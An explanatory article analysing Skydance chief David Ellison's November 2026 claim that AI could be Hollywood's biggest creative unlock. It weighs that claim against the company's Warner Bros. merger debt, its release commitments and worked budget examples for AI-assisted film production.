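# David Ellison's claim that AI could be "the biggest creative unlock in modern history"

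## Skydance after the Warner Bros. purchase

David Ellison is an American film producer and the co-chief executive of Skydance, the media company that owns Paramount Pictures, Warner Bros., HBO, CBS and CNN. On a quarterly earnings call on 9 November 2026, he told investors that artificial intelligence "has the potential to be the biggest creative unlock in modern history". He meant that AI could make it possible, or affordable, to film stories that would otherwise go unfilmed.

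Ellison is unusually able to act on that belief because his company releases more films in cinemas than any other. He also has financial reasons to hold it. Skydance had borrowed tens of billions of dollars to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, completing the purchase only a month before the call, and his family's fortune depends on a company that sells computing power to AI developers.

### Two mergers in fourteen months

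Ellison founded the original Skydance, a production company, in 2010. For years it was Paramount's partner on expensive action films, including several *Mission: Impossible* instalments and *Top Gun: Maverick*. Skydance then took over Paramount in a merger that closed on 7 August 2025, after more than a year of contention, according to AP's *Paramount and Skydance close their $8 billion merger* (2025). The merged company, Paramount Skydance, was the latest form of a conglomerate that the late Sumner Redstone once controlled and that had shrunk for years as audiences moved elsewhere.

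Paramount Skydance soon pursued a much larger company, Warner Bros. Discovery, which owned HBO, CNN and the Warner Bros. studio. Warner had signaled that it was open to offers, and in December 2025 it agreed to sell its studio and streaming businesses to Netflix. Paramount Skydance responded with a hostile bid, one that the target's management opposes. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* that Warner's leadership repeatedly sided with Netflix, until Paramount Skydance raised its offer for the whole company to $31 a share and Netflix withdrew. Paramount Skydance and Warner signed a merger agreement in late February 2026. In April, thousands of actors, writers and directors signed an open letter against the merger, warning of fewer jobs and less choice for audiences. The deal closed on 6 October, and the combined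 company took the name Skydance.

News reports put the price at either about $81 billion or about $110 billion. The smaller figure is what Warner's shareholders received. Skydance's *Paramount Completes Acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery* lists the payment as roughly $31.02 a share in cash, which implies about 2.6 billion shares. The larger figure also includes Warner's existing debt, which the buyer took on. Grantham-Philips puts that total at nearly $111 billion.

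Paramount Skydance needed outside financing to buy Warner, a much larger company. On the last day before the deal closed, the stock market valued Warner at $77.71 billion, about seven times the value of Paramount Skydance (Veiga, 2026, *Skydance now runs two of Hollywood's legacy film studios*).

Ellison defended the merger on technological grounds. On closing day, he told reporters that older media companies had allowed Netflix and Amazon to disrupt them: "They didn't transform, and they held on to the past for too long" (KSL, *Paramount wraps up mega Warner Bros merger to create Hollywood powerhouse Skydance*, a Reuters story). By this account, Hollywood had already suffered for missing one technical change, streaming. His optimism about AI a month later follows the same reasoning.

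He shares the top job with Ynon Kreiz, who previously ran the toymaker Mattel and was in charge there when it made *Barbie* with Warner Bros. In its November letter to shareholders, Skydance (2026) divides the company into three parts:

- Skydance Studios makes films and television programmes. It includes Paramount Pictures, Warner Bros. Pictures, New Line Cinema, Skydance Animation and DC Studios, the home of Superman and Batman.
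- Skydance Direct-to-Consumer runs the streaming services, chiefly HBO Max and Paramount+, which the company plans to sell as a bundle from early 2027.
- Skydance TV runs the television networks, with CBS at the centre.

Much of the company's profit still comes from television, but cable subscriptions are declining, and management wants streaming and the studios to supply a clear majority of revenue and profit by 2030. The plan therefore depends mainly on films and series, especially franchises, which are sets of characters and stories that one company owns and uses in film after film. By its own count, Skydance has about forty franchises that have each brought in at least $1 billion over the past 15 years.

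### Who paid

The money came partly from investors, who received shares, and partly from lenders. When the companies announced the agreement in February, the investors' part was $47 billion. Lawrence Investments, Larry Ellison's investment company, and RedBird Capital, a private investment firm, guaranteed all of it, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised the two backers.

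Larry Ellison, David's father, co-founded Oracle, which made its name in database software and now also builds and rents out data centres where AI companies, including OpenAI, train and run their models. Most of his wealth is in Oracle shares, so the family benefits from heavy use of AI even if films do not. David is therefore hardly a neutral observer of the technology, though this is not evidence that he is wrong about it. *Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance* (Fischer, 2026) explains that Larry also backstopped the purchase, agreeing to put in billions of dollars of equity to make sure that it went through.

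State investment funds from three Gulf countries took over a large share of that burden. They committed $24 billion, about half of the $47 billion, according to the entertainment site mxdwn, which cites a report in *Variety*: $10 billion from Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and $7 billion each from funds in Qatar and Abu Dhabi. Paramount Skydance said it expected the funds to own nearly 50% of the equity indirectly. They would have no voting rights, so the Ellisons would keep control. Critics, including Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the Federal Communications Commission, which had to approve the foreign ownership, argued that so much money could still buy influence behind the scenes.

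Elon Musk's part is less certain. Фильм Про's *Илон Маск инвестировал $1 млрд в Skydance* (2026), a Russian trade-press item that links to the Hollywood outlet Deadline, reports that he invested $1 billion in Skydance. Paramount declined to comment, and Musk had not confirmed the investment when the item appeared. Musk already had ties to Larry Ellison, who once sat on Tesla's board and helped him finance the purchase of Twitter. John Malone, the former head of Liberty Media, suggested that Musk might put in as much as $10 billion. He thought Skydance would need more money from shareholders because it had almost exhausted its capacity to borrow.

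### The debt

Reports of Skydance's debt after the purchase use either gross debt, which is everything the company owes, or net debt, which subtracts the cash it holds. Skydance had $87 billion of gross debt and about $10 billion in cash, according to EconoTimes' *Skydance Reports $87 Billion in Gross Debt After Warner Acquisition* (2026), which leaves about $77 billion net. The "about $80 billion" in many reports is the net figure, rounded or estimated. Veiga takes it from the research firm Morningstar. The company's own forecast in March was about $79 billion, as Matt Tracy reported at the time.

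Most of this debt is new, since Paramount owed only $14 billion at the end of 2025. To fund the purchase, it first arranged a bridge loan, a short-term loan that the buyer later replaces with longer-term borrowing. By April it had spread that loan over 18 banks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Paramount seals debt commitments backing Warner Bros. deal* (2026). Fischer puts the new debt raised by closing day at $52 billion, some of it at a yield of nearly 9%. Each percentage point of interest on $87 billion costs $870 million a year, enough to make four very expensive films.

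Lenders judge a debt load like this by the leverage ratio, which is net debt divided by annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (the last two are accounting charges for assets that lose value over time). In March the rating agency S&P warned that the ratio could reach about 8 when the deal closed and would still be around 4 three years later. TheWrap's *Paramount Downgraded to Junk Status by Fitch* reported that forecast and that a second agency, Fitch, had already downgraded the company's debt to junk. Skydance has set a more ambitious target of 3 by the end of 2029.

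Net debt of $80 billion, at eight times earnings, implies earnings of about $10 billion a year. Skydance puts its annual revenue at nearly $70 billion and expects growth in the middle single digits, with earnings eventually reaching around a quarter of revenue. If all of that happened by 2029, earnings would be about $20 billion, and net debt would have to fall to about $60 billion. The company therefore needs to double its earnings and pay off about $20 billion in three years, while its cable business declines. It is counting on at least $6 billion a year in synergies, the expected savings from combining the merged companies, much of which usually comes from job cuts. The experts interviewed for *Can Skydance Escape Its $80 Billion Debt Burden?* (Manfredi, 2026) doubted that the company could meet its targets without deeper cuts, new shareholders' money or the sale of some of its businesses.

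### Thirty films a year

A studio in this position would normally have an incentive to make fewer films, but Skydance has promised not to. The US Department of Justice closed its investigation of the merger after judging that it was unlikely to harm competition, but a group of states disagreed and sued in July 2026. They argued that the merged company would release less and charge more, harming workers and audiences.

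The two sides settled in September. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces Settlement In Paramount/Warner Bros. Lawsuit* (2026), 12 attorneys general secured a court-enforceable five-year commitment on film releases. The company also agreed to put at least $1.5 billion more into film production in the United States and to pay $47.5 million into a fund for workers affected by the merger. Veiga reports that the schedule is 30 films a year for the first two years and 32 a year for the next three, or 156 in total. Skydance has also said that each of its films will have at least 45 days in cinemas.

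Paramount Pictures expects to release 15 films in 2026, twice as many as the year before, so keeping the promise means maintaining that pace and releasing about as many from Warner. The company's plan allows for more than $30 billion a year in spending on all types of content, Manfredi reports. With the number of films fixed, the studios can save money only by spending less on making and selling each film, or by cutting overhead such as staff and buildings. Ellison would have good reason to want cheaper production even without AI.

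### What generative AI does in film production

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, video or sound after training on large numbers of examples. By late 2026 it has uses at nearly every stage of filmmaking. Language models draft and rewrite scenes, summarise scripts submitted to a studio, and list the sets, props and actors each scene needs. Image and video models turn a page of script into storyboards or a rough moving version of the sequence, so a director can try out camera positions before anyone builds a set. Effects artists use AI tools to cut actors out of their backgrounds, erase wires, make faces look older or younger, and generate whole shots, such as a distant city or a collapsing building. AI dubbing software can produce a translated voice that resembles the original actor's and adjust the lips to match. Editors can search footage by describing what they want,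 get a rough first assembly of a scene, or extend a shot by a second or two. Video models mostly produce short clips, though, so making a film from them still requires people to choose from many attempts and keep faces, costumes and light consistent from one shot to the next.

The obvious comparison for generative AI is computer-generated imagery (CGI), the digital effects that spread through film from the early 1990s. To put a dinosaur on screen with CGI, artists build a three-dimensional model, give it a skeleton and skin, animate its movements and set the lights, and then a computer calculates each frame. This takes a lot of skilled labour, but artists choose every detail and can change it later. A generative model produces the finished image more or less directly from a description or a few reference pictures, which removes much of the labour but also some of the control.

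Performers worry most about digital doubles and synthetic performers. A digital double is a computer model of a real performer's face, body or voice, which a studio can use to create a performance the person never recorded. That person can agree to the use and charge for it. A synthetic performer is an AI-made character that its makers present as an actor but that doesn't correspond to any one identifiable person, so it is much harder to say whom, if anyone, a studio should ask or pay. Audiences complain about "AI slop", which is cheap AI-made material produced in bulk.

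## What Ellison said on 9 November 2026

Ellison made his remark about a creative unlock while answering a question on an earnings call, a conference call in which a listed company's managers discuss quarterly results with investment analysts. Most of the call covered cost savings, debt and the planned streaming bundle. In his answer he made several claims about AI, and he was much surer of some than of others.

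### The setting

The earnings call took place on a Monday afternoon, five weeks after Skydance completed the Warner purchase. It was the merged company's first, as Manfredi noted in *Skydance Stock Sinks Over 8% After First Post-Merger Earnings Report* (2026). The results covered only Paramount Skydance because the third quarter ended on 30 September, before the merger. Manfredi reported the company's profit of $73 million in *Paramount Swings to $73 Million Profit in Q3* (2026).

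Ellison led his first earnings call in November 2025, three months after taking over Paramount, when the company reported a quarterly loss of $257 million, according to *The company plans multibillion dollar costcutting measures* (2025), from the City University of New York's journalism school. He had also spoken publicly as head of the merged company before the November 2026 call. On 6 October, the day the deal closed, he told employees at a staff meeting, "We are not coming together to manage decline", as Manfredi reported in *Skydance CEOs Tease 'Aggressive' Content Investment, 'Difficult Decisions' to Come* (2026). He and Kreiz also laid out their plans at a press event, which Cheng, Taylor and colleagues covered in *Over 30 Movies, a $40 Billion Content Spend and So Much Debt* (2026).

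The Chinese financial site 中金在线 published an AI-assisted translation of the November call, *Skydance(SKYD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), which gives context for the AI passage. Ellison opened with a short prepared statement that did not mention AI. He said he wanted to build the most technologically capable media company, with a single system behind streaming, live and traditional television. A Morgan Stanley analyst then asked what the managers had learned in their first month. Kreiz said he was especially excited by the technology going into the company's operations. Ellison talked about the new management structure and welcomed Jeremy Latcham. The company had announced Latcham's appointment to run DC Studios that morning, along with James Gunn's exit.

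AI came up later in the question session. Ellison began one sentence, "Regarding how AI will reshape our business, the answer is significantly", apparently in reply to an analyst who had just asked about this. The analyst may also have asked where the tools would come from, because 中金在线 adds in its summary that management would choose between building its own AI and bringing in partners based on the expected return.

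### The claims in order

*AI Slop War* (Strange, 2026) quotes the answer at length, and the table follows the order of its quotations. Ellison's connecting phrases suggest that he spoke in this order, moving from general beliefs to film production ("when you zoom out"), then to the company's internal work ("on an enterprise basis"), and finally to its streaming services ("from a product perspective").

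| Claim | Ellison's words | How firmly he put it |
|---|---|---|
| Handmade stories will earn a premium | "there will always be a premium for truly handcrafted storytelling" | Firmly. "Always" has no time limit, though he began with "we think" |
| Franchises gain value | "the value of franchise IP has never been more important" | Firmly, as a belief about the present |
| AI will not replace artists | "a tool for artists and will never be a replacement for them" | Very firmly, with no conditions |
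| Production will get easier and faster | "it's early days, but it strongly indicates that content will be easier to produce" | Cautiously at first, then with some confidence |
| AI could change film more than CGI did | "has the potential to be the biggest creative unlock in modern history" | With a clear hedge, which his next remarks weakened |
| Lower budgets will lead to more original films | "making the budgets more digestible" | Fairly confidently: "we think" the tools "will help" |
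| Every department will use AI and get more done | "Every discipline across the business will use these tools" | Flatly, but with no date |
| Streaming will become more personal | "personalization across sign-ups, registration and retention experiences" | As a list of uses, with no forecast attached |

("IP" is intellectual property, here the legal ownership of characters and stories.)

Ellison said only that AI "has the potential" to be the biggest creative unlock, so he could be right even if that never happens. He was also talking specifically about production. The quotation in GamesRadar+'s *After ousting James Gunn, Skydance boss says AI could become …* (2026), which credits the technology site The Verge, begins with "I think", which Strange leaves out.

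Ellison was less cautious when he went on to compare AI with CGI. He said the last comparable change was the arrival in the early 1990s of CGI and digital compositing, which combines separately made images into one shot. He said it was "hard to imagine" that AI would not have a bigger effect. This amounts to a prediction, so it is fair to report that he expects AI to matter more than CGI, but not that he expects it to be the biggest creative advance in modern history.

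It is also unclear what "modern history" covers. Taken literally, the phrase would mean comparing AI with synchronised sound, television and online video. Ellison named only CGI as a comparison, so he was probably thinking of filmmaking tools from the past few decades.

Ellison cited *Jurassic Park* and *Terminator 2* as films that CGI made possible. They illustrate how new technology can open up new stories, since no earlier film could have shown a man made of liquid metal so convincingly. But they are poor evidence that technology makes films cheaper, since *Terminator 2* cost around $100 million and was the most expensive film yet made when it came out in 1991. Ellison's hopes for AI depend heavily on cost. He argued that cheaper tools would let studios take chances on unproven ideas, and gave the first *Terminator* as an example of the kind of bet the industry now rarely makes. The history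 of CGI supports his claim that AI could widen what filmmakers can show, but it gives little reason to expect smaller budgets.

Ellison expects AI to bring more original films, but he also expects franchises to become more valuable in a world full of AI-made material. That would give a studio more reason to spend its money on Batman than on a newcomer's script. Both could happen if production costs fall so far that original films carry little financial risk, but he did not explain how Skydance would divide the savings between the two.

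"Never" is the boldest word in Ellison's answer. He described the company's AI tools as early, so it is odd for him to be certain about what they will not do in twenty or thirty years. He did begin the sentence with "we also continue to believe", which presents the claim as a conviction, and he gave no evidence for it in the passage.

### What he committed the company to

Ellison said very little. At the start of the call, Skydance's head of investor relations warned listeners that they would hear forward-looking statements involving risks and uncertainties. Companies give this warning because a 1995 US law largely protects them from investors' lawsuits over wrong forecasts if they identify the forecasts as such and attach meaningful warnings.

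The company's forecasts are a better guide to how far it relies on AI in filmmaking. Ellison indicated that they did not yet include any savings from AI in film production, according to Lang (2026), in *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden*. That could be ordinary prudence, since leaving out uncertain savings avoids disappointing investors if the savings never come. Still, on the subject he was most enthusiastic about, Ellison gave investors no figure they could later check.

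Management was more specific about software. Skydance wants to combine the technology behind Paramount+ and HBO Max in about a year. A smaller job, moving the free service Pluto TV onto the Paramount+ platform and absorbing another service, BET+, took about 18 months. 中金在线 reports that management expects AI tools to speed up the work this time. Outsiders will be able to see whether the services merge on schedule, but it will be hard to tell how much AI helped.

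Strange took Ellison to mean that Skydance would use AI to make CGI and special effects cheaper, not to replace actors and artists. That may turn out to be the policy, but Ellison did not limit AI to effects, and he expected every department to use it. GamesRadar+ was more cautious and called it unclear how far AI would feature in upcoming Skydance projects, "if at all".

### How the headlines put it

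Journalists who put the "creative unlock" line in their headlines mostly kept the hedge. GamesRadar+ wrote that AI "could become" the biggest creative unlock. The Chinese technology site IT之家, also drawing on The Verge, wrote in its headline that AI "may" become the biggest creative breakthrough in *film* history (*派拉蒙天舞 CEO：AI 可能成为电影史上最大创意突破，助力原创叙事诞生*, 2026). That claim is narrower than Ellison's and arguably closer to what he meant.

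Some writers reported Ellison's hopes as a plan and left out his uncertainty. According to Strange's headline, Ellison had "Just Revealed How He'll Use AI to Reshape Hollywood", but he had named no film, tool or date. Lang wrote that AI "would" make production faster and cheaper, and omitted the warning that it was early days. The headline on Lang's article, about Skydance betting on AI to reduce its debt, fairly describes the company's plans for office work and programming but is misleading about filmmaking, as Lang's own point about the forecasts shows.

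Other reporters did not treat AI as the main news. Reuters' *Skydance details cost cuts, sets streaming bundle for early next year* (2026) led with the two announcements most likely to affect the company's finances soon.

### What he had said before

Ellison and his company had said much of this before. When his production company agreed in July 2024 to take over Paramount, he was already telling investors that he wanted to make it a technology business as well as a media business. On the November 2025 earnings call, Paramount Skydance promised both efficiencies across the organisation and loyalty to its creative mission, saying that storytelling "is and always will be the heart and soul" of its work. A year later, Ellison again promised savings and offered the same reassurance, this time with AI as the source of the savings.

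His line about artists was not new either, as the words "continue to believe" show. Skydance made a similar claim about franchises in its letter to shareholders on the day of the call. The company expected demand for "premium content and global franchises" to keep growing, but did not give AI as the reason. On the call, Ellison tied the value of franchises to "a world of artificial intelligence".

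Ellison had earlier suggested that a studio could use AI to test 15 to 20 versions of a film, an idea Barmack (2026) discusses in *David Ellison's AI Plan*, published the day after the October events. Barmack expected the company's debt to push it towards AI in the back office first. Ellison's remarks about productivity in every department fit that expectation, as do the company's plans for AI in programming, purchasing and payments.

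Ellison has separately promised that Skydance will keep taking creative risks on films like *Sinners*, Warner's original vampire film of 2025, according to *Skydance boss David Ellison promises company will still take 'original' risks*. In November he added a way to pay for such films. Testing many versions of a film is mainly a way to make a planned release safer, whereas cheaper production, if it arrives, could change which films a studio is willing to start.

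## Whether cheaper production would bring more original films

Ellison thinks studios turn down unproven ideas because films cost too much, and that AI will cut costs far enough to change their minds. An original film, for this purpose, is one that neither continues an earlier film nor adapts a book, play, game or television series. For cheaper production to bring more of them, four things have to be true:

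1. High budgets are what keep studios from backing original films.
2. AI lowers the costs that make those budgets high.
3. Studios spend the savings on riskier films.
4. Enough people pay to see those films.

### The price of *The Terminator*

Ellison's example on the call was James Cameron's *The Terminator*. Strange quotes him as saying that it cost $4 million in 1983 and that filming it again today, shot for shot, would cost $60 million to $70 million, at least fifteen times as much.

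The comparison needs correcting for both the original budget and inflation. Cameron shot the film in 1984, and the usual figure for its budget is $6.4 million. Some accounts give $4 million as an early budget that the backers later raised, which may be where Ellison got his number. US consumer prices have slightly more than tripled since then, so $6.4 million in 1984 is about $20 million today. If Ellison is right about the cost of a remake, the film would now cost about three times as much in real terms, an increase of $40 million to $50 million. AI can't undo general inflation, so that increase is the most it could save without making the film cheaper in real terms than it was in 1984.

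Ellison did not explain where the extra money would go. Some of it would probably go to wages. Film crews' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, even though crews do not light a set much faster than they did forty years ago. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and a labour-saving technology could ease this kind of problem. A big studio would probably also pay its leads more, shoot for longer and replace Cameron's puppets and stop-motion with CGI, but then it would no longer be remaking the film shot for shot.

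Smaller companies still make films of this kind for much less. *M3GAN*, about a murderous robot doll, cost about $12 million and took in around $180 million worldwide in 2023. *Ex Machina* cost about $15 million and won the Oscar for visual effects. *Upgrade*, a 2018 thriller about a man with a computer chip in his spine, reportedly cost $3 million, less than *The Terminator* after adjusting for inflation. None of them needed generative AI. Blumhouse, the company behind *M3GAN* and *Upgrade*, keeps budgets down partly by paying people small fees and a share of any profit. So $60 million to $70 million is better understood as a major studio's budget for such a story than as the amount the story requires.

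### How much budgets matter to studios

*The Terminator* is also an awkward example because Hemdale, a small independent company, produced it, and none of the largest studios backed it even at $6.4 million. A low budget reduces the loss if an unknown idea fails, but it doesn't make the idea any better known. Sequels attract studios because the audience already knows the characters.

Studios sometimes give original films high budgets. Warner made *Sinners* for a reported $90 million or more, but it was paying for the record of the director, Ryan Coogler, and the star, Michael B. Jordan, as much as for the idea. Coogler had already made *Creed* and *Black Panther*, and Jordan had appeared in both.

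Ellison could reasonably reply that he had someone else in mind, a first-time filmmaker with an original idea and no star. Cameron nearly fit that description when he made *The Terminator*, since he had directed only *Piranha II*, but Schwarzenegger had already had a hit with *Conan the Barbarian*. Newcomers do get original films made, but often in horror, where a house and a small cast are enough. An idea that needs a ruined city or an army of machines requires a budget that few studios will trust to a beginner, so cost probably is the main obstacle for those films.

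As an invented but realistic example, suppose an original film costs $65 million to make, the middle of Ellison's range, and $60 million to market. A hit eventually returns $300 million to the studio after cinemas have taken their share, and a flop returns $40 million. To break even on average on the $125 million it spends, the studio needs a chance of a hit of 85/260, or about 33%. Each $10 million cut from the budget lowers that break-even chance by about four percentage points. As Ellison hopes, a studio with smaller budgets can therefore afford to back films that are less likely to succeed.

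### Where a film's money goes

How much the odds change depends on which costs AI can reduce. Film accountants divide a budget into "above the line" costs (fees for the writer, director, producers and leading actors) and "below the line" costs (the crew, sets, equipment, effects and most other things). Marketing has a separate budget. The table below breaks down the costs of the imaginary $65 million film. The savings shown are assumptions, including a 50% cut in the cost of effects work, which is about what Netflix has reported on one project.

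| Part | Cost | What AI touches | Assumed saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer, director, producers, cast | $15 million | Little, unless actors work fewer days | None |
| Crew, sets, locations, equipment | $25 million | Generated backgrounds replace some sets and travel; better planning shortens the shoot | $5 million |
| Visual effects | $15 million | Most tasks, from erasing wires to generating whole shots | $7.5 million |
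| Editing, music, insurance, other | $10 million | Rough edits, sound repair, dubbing | $1 million |
| Marketing | $60 million | Making trailers and posters, but not the price of advertising space | None |

The total saving is $13.5 million, which is 21% of the production budget but only 11% of everything the studio spends on the film. It lowers the required chance of a hit from 33% to 27.5%. A studio would notice that, but it would still be spending two and a half times as much on production as *The Terminator* cost in today's money.

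AI would save a smaller share of the budget on films with expensive stars. *Did David Fincher's AI Brad Pitt Just Hand Hollywood the Blueprint* (Strange, 2026) gives figures for *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, which David Fincher directed for Netflix with heavy use of AI. It cost roughly $120 million. Brad Pitt reportedly received $40 million of that, and Fincher and the screenwriter, Quentin Tarantino, shared another $40 million. If AI had halved the cost of everything else, the total would have fallen by only 17%. The split is extreme because Netflix pays unusually large fees up front, as its films earn too little in cinemas for stars to take a share. Still, it suggests that AI would save the largest share on the films Ellison says he wants, whose unknown casts leave more of the budget open to savings.

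Marketing is the harder problem, because an original film starts with no public awareness and may need more advertising than a sequel of the same size. Skydance plans to cut $1 billion a year from marketing, partly by combining campaigns, according to Lang. In its November letter to shareholders, Skydance also promises to fit each film's marketing to the size of the opportunity, as it already does at Paramount. A small campaign could make a small original film viable, but it could also leave audiences unaware of the film.

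### What productions have saved so far

Netflix has published the most figures. In July 2025 its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said the Argentine science-fiction series *El Eternauta* had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. The creators worked with Eyeline Studios, a Netflix production unit, and finished the sequence ten times faster than they could have with traditional effects tools, according to The Star's *Netflix says it used GenAI in Argentine TV series* (2025). The show could not have afforded the scene otherwise. Since AI made a new scene possible rather than reducing the cost of one Netflix would have paid for anyway, the case is better evidence for Ellison's "unlock" than for his claim about cheaper budgets.

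A year later, Netflix said the production team on *The American Experiment*, a documentary series, had completed 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage in half the time and at half the cost of earlier options, according to The National CIO Review's *Netflix Uses AI to Increase Output and Cut Production Time*. As a share of the whole series' cost, the saving is much smaller. Film Stories' *Netflix has used generative AI in around 300 of its films* (2026) reports that Netflix used generative AI in around 300 titles that year, mostly in post-production, the work that follows filming.

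Netflix also bought InterPositive, the actor Ben Affleck's film technology company, in March 2026, reportedly for up to $600 million. In July, Sarandos described the results of the purchase as still "early days", according to Fortune (2026), the same phrase Ellison used about Skydance's tools in November.

Other filmmakers have described their use of AI without giving a measured saving. Amazon's biblical drama *House of David* used it for hundreds of shots in its second season. Fincher shot the background of a beach scene in *Cliff Booth* without his lead actors, who were unavailable, and added them later from body scans. Strange is certain that AI saved Fincher millions but thinks a body double filmed from behind would have worked just as well. If so, part of the saving exists only in comparison with an expensive method the film didn't need.

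The same difficulty affects the largest claimed saving so far, for Doug Liman's *Bitcoin*, a thriller about the creator of the cryptocurrency. Liman filmed the cast, including Casey Affleck and Gal Gadot, in what *Inside Doug Liman's $70 Million AI-Made Movie Starring Casey Affleck* (Zemler, 2026) calls a gray box, and AI supplied the locations and lighting afterwards. The film cost $70 million. Its producer, Ryan Kavanaugh, told TheWrap in March 2026 that making it conventionally would have cost over $300 million, because the script has about 200 locations, from Antarctica to Las Vegas. Later that year he put the conventional cost at $200 million, according to *Голливуд перестаёт бояться ИИ*, Фильм Про's summary of a *Variety* article. The claimed saving therefore fell from over $230 million to $130 million, although the film's cost had not changed.

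Kavanaugh later said that costs other than the main creative talent fell from $130 million to $35 million. The cost of that talent must then have fallen from $70 million to $35 million, although AI is not supposed to make stars and directors cheaper. Perhaps a shorter shoot reduced their fees, or the hypothetical version of the film had a more expensive cast. Kavanaugh also has a financial stake in these figures, since his company, Acme, sells this way of working to other studios.

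No Film School's *Doug Liman Just Shot a $70M AI Thriller in a Gray Box* objected that only the largest effects films cost $300 million, and that a story about a journalist investigating Bitcoin would hardly be one of them. Without AI, Liman would surely have cut the script to fit the budget, as directors usually do, rather than film in 200 places. The better comparison is between a $70 million film with 200 locations and a $70 million film with perhaps twenty. That again makes AI look more like a way to put more on screen than a way to spend less.

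The producers still relied on many people, though much of the work moved from the set to the computer. The film employed 107 cast members and 154 crew, much like other productions of its budget, and then 55 AI artists for 30 weeks of post-production, according to the newsletter FutureParty.

If Kavanaugh's proportions held elsewhere, Ellison's argument would be much stronger. Cutting everything except talent by 73% would bring the hypothetical $65 million film down to $28.5 million, not far above the real cost of *The Terminator*, and the studio would need a hit only 19% of the time. If studios saved at Netflix's rate, and only on effects, the change would be modest. Ellison's case depends more on which of these is closer to the truth than on anything else about the technology, and Skydance has released no production figures.

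### What studios did with CGI

Ellison compared AI to CGI, but both of the films he credited to CGI, *Jurassic Park* and *Terminator 2*, drew on existing material. *Terminator 2* was a sequel, and *Jurassic Park* was based on a bestselling novel and started a franchise that is still running. CGI let Steven Spielberg show whole dinosaurs moving in daylight, but it did not make studios more willing to back unfamiliar stories.

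The average cost of making a film at the major studios rose from about $30 million in 1993 to about $71 million in 2007, the last year for which their trade association published the figure. After inflation, that is an increase of about two thirds. CGI was only one cause, alongside star salaries and the money then coming in from DVDs and foreign cinemas. It contributed because individual effects became cheaper and directors ordered far more of them. *Jurassic Park* contains about six minutes of CGI, while a superhero film now has thousands of effects shots. The same could easily happen with AI. If it halves the price of an effect, directors may order three times as many, which would increase total spending on effects.

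Model makers and stop-motion animators lost much of their work to computer artists, who built a far larger effects industry. That industry was never very secure, because studios made effects companies compete on fixed prices and moved work to wherever governments offered subsidies. The effects company Rhythm & Hues filed for bankruptcy in February 2013, days before its work on *Life of Pi* won an Oscar.

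Meanwhile the most popular films became less original, despite three decades of better effects. None of the ten highest-grossing films of 1993 in American cinemas was a sequel, and three of them, *Sleepless in Seattle*, *In the Line of Fire* and *Cliffhanger*, came from original screenplays. In 2024, nine of the top ten were sequels or prequels and the other, *Wicked*, was an adaptation. These lists show what people watched, not everything that studios made. CGI also did not cause the whole change, and foreign audiences' familiarity with characters such as Spider-Man probably mattered as much.

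Two other films would support Ellison's claim better than the two examples he chose. *The Matrix* (1999) was an original story that depended on digital effects, and its directors, the Wachowskis, had made only one film before it. It cost about $63 million, and Warner Bros., which Ellison now runs, took the risk. Gareth Edwards made his first feature, *Monsters* (2010), for around $500,000, creating the effects himself on a home computer. It is probably the closest example of what Ellison has in mind. Cheap effects gave Edwards his chance, but Warner then hired him to direct a franchise film, *Godzilla*.

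### What Skydance is likely to do with the savings

A company that saves money on production does not have to spend it on more films. The National CIO Review reports that Netflix expects to put money saved through AI into additional programming, which could mean more films but not necessarily riskier ones. Skydance's stated priorities, by contrast, are growth and debt repayment.

Even if the studios kept all the savings, cheaper production would not favour original films, because it would cut the cost of sequels by more. A fifth off a $200 million superhero sequel is $40 million, while a fifth off a $65 million original is $13 million. A studio choosing between the two for one place on its schedule would save about three times as much on the sequel. Ellison's reasoning works if a lack of money is what stops an original film from going ahead, but less well if the film has to compete with a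 Batman film for the same release date.

The promise of 30 films a year is a stronger reason to expect original films from Skydance than anything Ellison said about AI. Fuster (2026) notes in *The Skydance Film Enigma* that no single company has ever released so many. Skydance has about forty billion-dollar franchises, and some of those, such as *NCIS*, are television series. Even if all forty produced a new film every three years, which is faster than most could manage, they would supply only about 13 films a year. Smaller franchises, book adaptations and remakes could supply some of the other 17, but original films would be hard to avoid, and a studio with little money to spare would want them to be cheap.

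Ellison also has some record of following through on plans to release more films. In November 2025, when Paramount was releasing roughly eight films a year, he set a target of at least 15 for 2026, according to TheWrap's *Is Paramount Buying WBD?*. The studio expects to meet that target, which he set without waiting for AI to make films cheaper.

The films that Skydance has announced are mostly familiar. In the November letter, the company names 15 films for the last two months of 2026 and for 2027. Ten of them continue or lead into earlier films:

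- *Focker-in-Law*, which Paramount distributes only outside the United States
- *Dune: Part Three*
- *The Angry Birds Movie 3*
- *Sonic the Hedgehog 4*
- *A Quiet Place Part III*
- *Godzilla x Kong: Supernova*
- *Man of Tomorrow*, a Superman film
- *A Minecraft Movie Squared*
- a prequel to *Ocean's Eleven*
- *The Lord of the Rings: The Hunt for Gollum*

Three more come from books: *The Cat in the Hat*, *Ebenezer* and *Children of Blood and Bone*. The other two are *K-Pop: The Debut* and *Mr. Irrelevant*, an American football film the company is making with the NFL.

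Two original films out of 15 is a low share, but the 15 aren't a fair sample. Companies tell shareholders about familiar titles, and the letter names only nine films for 2027, less than a third of the annual output Skydance has promised. Earlier managers chose many of these projects before the merger. The films Ellison approves in 2027 will be a better test, and most of them will reach cinemas in 2028 and 2029.

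So far Ellison has promised original films without saying how many. In October, when asked about the company's debt, he said, "You absolutely will see us tell original stories", according to *Skydance boss David Ellison promises company will still take 'original' risks*.

### Whether audiences would come

Recent releases show that there is an audience for original films. *Sinners* took in about $370 million worldwide, received 16 Oscar nominations, more than any film before it, and won four. *Heart of the Beast*, which David Ayer directed for Paramount, had grossed more than $180 million by the time of the November letter, ahead of the studio's *PAW Patrol: The Dino Movie* at more than $160 million. Ayer's film stars Brad Pitt, so its success supports the view that people will pay for an unfamiliar story but is little evidence that they will pay for one with an unfamiliar cast.

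Cheaper production would also reduce the losses on unpopular films, but it wouldn't give people a reason to see them. A month before *Sinners*, Warner released *The Alto Knights*, a gangster film with Robert De Niro in two roles. It cost about $45 million and took in about $10 million, of which cinemas kept roughly half. If AI had halved the production cost, Warner would have lost less, but it would still have lost most of what it spent.

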